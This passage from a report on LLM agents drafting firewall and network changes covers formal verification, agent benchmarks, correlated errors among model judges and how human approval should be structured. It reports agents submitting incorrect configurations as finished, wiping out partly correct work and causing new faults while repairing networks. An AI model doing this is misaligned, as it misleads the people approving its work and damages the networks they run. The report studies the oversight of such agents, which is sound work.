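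An accurate diagnosis can come with a bad fix. Protogeros and colleagues asked nine models to diagnose each damaged network and then repair it. GPT-5.2 scored 76.8 out of 100 for its diagnoses but fully repaired only 25.5 per cent of the networks. The diagnosis score is less certain than the repair rate, because three language models graded the diagnoses, while software checked the repairs by calculating how the repaired network would behave.

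Agents also submit incorrect work as finished. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning submitted a correct configuration in 38 per cent of runs and an incorrect one in 40 per cent. The best performer, DeepSeek-V4-Pro without extended reasoning, submitted a correct configuration in 73 per cent of runs and an incorrect one in 3 per cent, so about one in 23 of its submissions was incorrect. Most of the remaining runs reached the 20-turn limit.

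The approval screen should show the calculated effect of the change before the agent's summary. If the summary describes "the application servers" and the calculation lists 3,100 office computers, the mismatch is a reason to refuse the change.

### How software calculates the effect of a change

Network verification is the use of logic to establish what a network's configuration allows, without sending any traffic. For a single firewall that applies the first matching rule, the logic is short. The firewall passes a packet if the packet matches some allow rule and matches none of the rules before it. Call the set of packets that pass before the change A, the set that pass afterwards B, and the set that the ticket asks for R. Four questions then cover what an approver wants to know:

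| Question | Packets to look for |
|---|---|
| What access is new? | In B but not in A |
| What access disappears? | In A but not in B |
| What access is new and unrequested? | In B, but not in A or R |
| What requested access is still missing? | In R but not in B |

For the mistyped rule, the third question matches TCP packets to port 5432 on the database from the 65,280 addresses in 10.20.0.0/16 that are outside 10.20.4.0/24. For the correct rule, the third and fourth questions match no packets.

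A computer cannot answer these questions by trying every packet. A source address, a destination address and a port number together have 80 binary digits, which gives 2⁸⁰ combinations. Testing them all at a billion packets a second would take 38 million years, according to ahelwer.ca's *Checking Firewall Equivalence with Z3* (2018). Z3, a Microsoft program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, can compare two firewalls in a fraction of a second because it handles whole sets of packets together. The single condition "the first 16 binary digits match 10.20" covers 65,536 addresses. Z3 either returns an example that satisfies the formula, such as a packet from 10.20.9.17, or proves that none exists.

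Microsoft was among the first companies to use this method on a working network. In 2012, while the company was still building out its Azure cloud, Karthick Jayaraman and Nikolaj Bjørner saw that firewall rule lists translate directly into logical formulas. They developed SecGuru, a tool that Microsoft says replaced manual "what-if" reviews of rule updates with automated analysis. The company first used it to catch errors in updates to existing firewall policies in Azure's data centres.

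A change can also depend on routes and on other firewalls. Batfish, an open-source tool that researchers introduced in 2015, analyses a whole network. A comparison with it takes five steps:

1. Engineers collect a snapshot of every device's configuration. Batfish works offline from such snapshots and needs no access to the live network, as Network to Code's *How to Build an ACL Auditor with Batfish* explains.
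2. Batfish translates the files into a common model and works out each device's forwarding table, which determines where the device sends packets for each address range. *Proposal of an Automatic Verification Method for Network Configuration Model* (2025) describes this translation.
3. An engineer asks a reachability question, such as which packets from office computers can arrive at the payments database.
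4. The engineer applies the draft to a copy of the snapshot and repeats the calculation.
5. A query called differentialReachability reports how the places a packet can reach differ between the two versions.

*Network Analysis with Parametric NetKAT* (2026) builds on these queries, using a different mathematical language to answer closely related questions about two of Batfish's tutorial networks. The larger network has about 200,000 lines of routing information.

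The raw comparison can be too long to read. *Relational Network Verification* (2024) describes engineers who checked planned changes by comparing the paths that traffic took before and after. Software grouped traffic whose path changed in the same way, but the lists still ran from tens of entries to more than 10,000. Experienced engineers could audit only tens of entries a day. At 50 a day, a list of 10,000 would take 200 working days. Omissions were also hard to spot, because a planned change that didn't happen leaves no entry.

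Comparing the requested access with the access the change would produce solves much of this problem, because approvers read only the access nobody asked for and the requested access that is still missing. The comparison should also cover all possible traffic. The engineers in that account compared the paths of traffic seen during the previous hour, which can miss a path nobody has used yet. Nearly all the access that the mistyped payments rule opens is unused on the day somebody applies it.

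### What the calculation leaves out

Verification can prove that a change matches a stated policy, but not that the policy is right. If an intruder openly requests all of 10.20.0.0/16 in a ticket, R contains the whole range, so the list of unrequested access is empty. A standing rule that only the application servers may reach the payments database would catch the draft, because the rule does not depend on the ticket. Somebody still has to write that rule and update it as the servers change.

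The model may also misrepresent the equipment. According to *Self-evolving network verifiers* (2026), Batfish's maintainers report spending a decade adding manufacturers' features and tracking down undocumented behaviour in router software. The alternative is emulation, in which engineers run the manufacturer's own software on virtual devices. Emulation covers every feature the software supports, but it tests only the situation the engineers set up and needs far more computing power. *Aether* (2026), which compares the two approaches, finds that the more closely a method matches the real network, the smaller the networks it can handle. It also notes that Batfish checks only forwarding and access lists.

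*Self-evolving network verifiers* suggests combining the two. Software would continually compare the logical model with an emulated network, and a language model would rewrite the logical model wherever they disagreed. The proposal, which is still a vision, would keep the emulator as the standard for correctness. This matters because a language model that wrote both the drafts and the checks could put the same misunderstanding into both.

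Configuration files also omit live state, such as the firewall's table of open connections, so the comparison can miss an intruder's surviving session. The comparison also may not show how traffic would flow after a cable fails. Protogeros and colleagues checked each network in only one condition, with no extra failures, although operators often need their rules to hold when links go down.

### How well agents write network changes

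Several studies from the past year have measured how often language models get network changes right. Two are described above. *NetAgentBench* (Twabi, Ding and Kondo, 2026) gave agents tasks from basic to expert level. *Natural Language Interface for Firewall Configuration* (Taghiyev and Aslanbayli, 2025) translated plain-language requests into rules for one manufacturer's firewalls.

| Study | Task | Systems | Result |
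|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 480 configuration tasks on emulated networks, with up to 20 turns each | Four models, each with and without extended reasoning | 4.6% to 85.2% of tasks completed |
| Protogeros and colleagues | 231 repairs to networks of 20 to 754 devices, without tools | Nine models | Best model fully repaired 25.5% |
| Twabi and colleagues | Configuration tasks of rising difficulty | Four agents | Solved basic tasks, broke down on expert ones |
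| Taghiyev and Aslanbayli | Hand-made firewall requests | One prototype | About 85% matched the reference exactly |

The top two rows are not directly comparable because Liu and colleagues let agents inspect the network, test a change and correct it, while Protogeros and colleagues asked for a repair in one pass. Feedback seems to help. In *TopoIntent* (2026), one round of test results raised the share of access-rule tests that passed from 0.78 to 0.88, though on only 14 cases. Developers have released newer models since these experiments, so today's best agents may well do better.

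Only one of the four studies focuses on firewalls, and the scores may not reflect the errors that matter most for the payments database. Liu and colleagues tested for unwanted behaviour only where the task explicitly prohibited it. They acknowledge that a configuration could pass every test and still open access outside the task, as the mistyped rule would.

The repair study checked whether repairs caused new damage. GPT-5.2 repaired the most networks, but its own repairs had caused 8.6 per cent of the broken properties counted in its scoring. Claude 4.5 Opus fully repaired almost as many networks, and its figure was 3.5 per cent. A company that chose between the two by repair rate alone would pick GPT-5.2, even though it causes more new damage.

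Agents can also fail in ways an approver might not expect. On expert tasks, some agents tested by Twabi and colleagues repeated commands that had no effect, while others destroyed partly correct configurations. This fits the broader finding of Bilal and colleagues that evidence for language models in operations is fairly strong when the models only read and diagnose, but much less complete when they change configurations.

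### A question the user can answer

Approvers can catch some faults more easily if software shows them a specific case of what a change does. *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) describes Clarify, a prototype for requests whose effect depends on where the new rule goes in the list. Its worked example is about routing policy, which decides which routes a network accepts or announces.

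The user types a request in English. A language model writes the new rule and a short formal statement of what the rule should do. The user checks that statement, and Batfish then tests the rule against it. Next, Clarify compares possible positions for the rule in the list and looks for a case in which they produce different results. The user sees one route, with its address range and other attributes, and chooses whether the network should permit it and change its priority value, or reject it. Clarify then puts the rule in the position that matches that choice.

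If the new rule overlaps with many old ones, a full version would ask about the middle one first and rule out half the remaining positions after each answer. About seven questions would be enough for 100 overlapping rules. The current prototype, which Mondal and colleagues call a toy demonstration, offers only the top and bottom of the list and does not yet handle firewall rules.

However, the problem it addresses is common. Of 11,088 access lists on a university campus, 37.7 per cent contained rules that matched some of the same packets but treated them differently. About half of those lists were simple cases in which one rule matched every packet the other did, as a default block does.

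For the payments rule, the screen could show the approver this question: "Office computer 10.20.9.17 tries to open the payments database. Should it succeed?" The software would choose an example of access that the rule allows but nobody requested, so the question would be about the rule's error.

In other designs, the user gives a more general confirmation. In Lin, Zhou and Yu (2025), *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control*, an agent checks its understanding with the user, asks for missing details, runs a verifier and then presents the configuration for review. The framework is meant for people without networking expertise, who may be able to say what they want but are poorly equipped to judge the resulting configuration.

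### Whether a second model would miss the same faults

A company short of reviewers might use a different language model as the second approver. This check is less useful if the model misses the same faults as the agent and the remaining human approver.

Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that, across more than 350 models, this rate reached 60 per cent on some tests. Chance alone would produce 33 per cent if a question had three equally tempting wrong answers. Part of the gap arises because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

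The overlap was larger between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. A better reviewer may therefore make fewer errors, but a larger share of them may be errors that other models also make. Goel and colleagues (2025) used a measure that also accounts for correct answers and the probabilities that models assign to their answers, and also found correlated errors across developers.

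Later work examined models as judges of other systems' output, which is closer to the approver's job. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would provide the same information:

10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most about 4.8 independent judges (1 ÷ 0.21). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports a worse case, in which the best single judge outperformed the panel because the other judges made the same mistakes as one another.

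A different kind of software may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built to make judgements. The language models also made nearly all of one such product's confident errors, even when set to reason at length.

None of these experiments involved firewall rules. The correlation of 0.21 is lower than the 0.5 used earlier for two human reviewers with similar training. A model could be a valuable extra reader if its errors overlapped little with the human approver's. An organization could measure this overlap by planting faults.

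A greater concern is that a reviewing model may share the drafting agent's weaknesses. The faults left in an agent's draft are often ones the agent could not detect, and a similar model is likely to miss them too. Both models may also accept the same forged ticket.

### The power to refuse and the power to approve

Software can take part in approval without replacing either person if it can only reject changes, because both people must still approve every change that reaches the network. If it can approve in place of one of them, some changes will reach the network that that person would have stopped.

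| Software | Cost of a mistaken refusal | Cost of a missed fault | Suitable authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed checker | The change waits while people correct the checker's policy | Two people may still catch the fault | Refuse, with no exception for a single change |
| Language model that can object | The change waits while people read the objection | Two people may still catch the fault | Refuse, unless two people overrule it and record why |
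| Language model that can approve | The change waits for a person | Only one person is left to catch the fault | None under dual control |

A deterministic checker always gives the same answer for the same input, and the wording of a ticket cannot sway the result. Taghiyev and Aslanbayli's prototype includes one, called the Safety Gate, which blocks rules that allow traffic from any source to any destination and rules that omit essentials such as the protocol. It would accept the mistyped payments rule, which names a source, a destination and a protocol. The prototype also runs Batfish, but only to check syntax and references, and the results do not block anything. Taghiyev and Aslanbayli leave reachability questions for later work. A company would need to add a rule to the gate about the payments database before the gate could protect it.

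Lira, Caicedo and Da Fonseca (2025), in *Network Self-Configuration based on Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*, describe three kinds of invented model output: commands with unsupported syntax, references to things that do not exist on the network, and commands that depart from the user's goal. A fixed checker can reliably catch the first two. Catching the third requires judging what the user wanted, and a language model may be able to raise a useful objection, for example that a ticket about one application does not explain why a whole office needs access.

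If the model objects too often, reviewers will soon learn to overrule it, and its veto will be worthless. Suppose four of 200 drafts are faulty, and the model objects to 60 per cent of the faulty ones and 5 per cent of the sound ones. On average, it will raise 2.4 correct objections and 9.8 mistaken ones, so only about one in five will be correct. The company should tune the model to object less often, even if it then misses more faults, because the two human approvers can still catch them.

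A checker can also make approvers less careful, because they may see a green tick and assume that the software has dealt with safety. The screen should state exactly what the software tested, such as "no address outside 10.20.4.0/24 gains access to the payments database", rather than give a general verdict. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between what a system can infer, what it can verify and what it has authority to do. A model's assessment that a rule looks safe is an inference, however confidently worded, and should not count as proof.

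### Two hundred proposals a day

Agents can produce drafts far faster than people can read them. In the repair study, one attempt by GPT-5.2 cost 16 cents. At that price, 200 drafts cost $32. If each draft then takes an approver ten minutes to review properly, the time needed is:

200 × 10 = 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours for each approver

Two approvals for every draft take about 67 hours a day, the full working time of more than eight people. If the company assigns only one person to each approval, each has 2.4 minutes per draft in an eight-hour day with no breaks, but the log will still show two approvals for each change.

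Most of the reduction in review time has to come from requiring fewer reviews. If, under the three tiers described earlier, 120 of the drafts need no prior approval, 50 need one and 30 need two, the reviews take about 18 hours a day, which three people could share. Approvers can also review repeated changes as a group. When an agent proposes the same rule for 40 firewalls, they can read it once, along with its combined effect and any firewall where the result differs.

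The company should also make the agent wait for the approvers. A person who spends ten minutes on each draft can review 48 in eight hours, so the system should stop accepting new drafts once the queue holds a day's work. Otherwise, approvers can clear the queue only by spending less time on each draft.

The approval rate is a poor test of whether approvers are still reading the drafts. If 196 of 200 drafts are sound, a perfect reviewer approves 98 per cent and someone who clicks "allow" every time approves 100 per cent. Drafts with planted faults separate the two much more clearly, because the perfect reviewer refuses all of them and the other refuses none.

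### Approving results instead of steps

Some people argue, with good reason, that humans should review the result of an agent's work instead of approving each action. In the NetConfArena tests, the best performer needed nearly 14 turns for an average task. At 200 tasks a day, a system that asked permission for every turn would produce about 2,700 requests. Many would be harmless, since checks made up more than half of the stronger agents' configuration and checking work. Approvers would see each action separately, and no single request would show the final effect.

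Companies that sell agents also benefit from this argument, because a product that interrupts its users less looks faster and is easier to sell. The argument may still be right, but a buyer should ask for evidence that reviewers catch more faults when they see only results, not just that they spend less time.

Reviewing the result instead of each step works well on an emulated copy of the network, where the agent can try a rule, break something and repair it without affecting anyone. When it has finished, two people review the complete change and its calculated effect before the executor applies exactly that change to the live network.

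If the agent works directly on the live network, people see the result only after the network has passed through every intermediate state. Twabi and colleagues describe an agent that applies the same four routing commands a second time. The configuration ends up unchanged, but one command briefly silences every connection on the router before the next command restores the one that is needed, and neighbouring routers may drop their links in the meantime. An agent that deletes a block and adds a corrected version a few seconds later also leaves a gap, which a comparison of the first and last configurations would not show.

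Reviewing live results can suit changes that a company can fully reverse, such as removing the canteen-menu rule under a timer. It does not suit a rule that opens the payments database, because someone could steal data before the review. A successful trial on an emulated copy does not remove that danger, because the copy has no intruder in it. Before the rule goes live, two people still have to decide who should be able to reach the real database.
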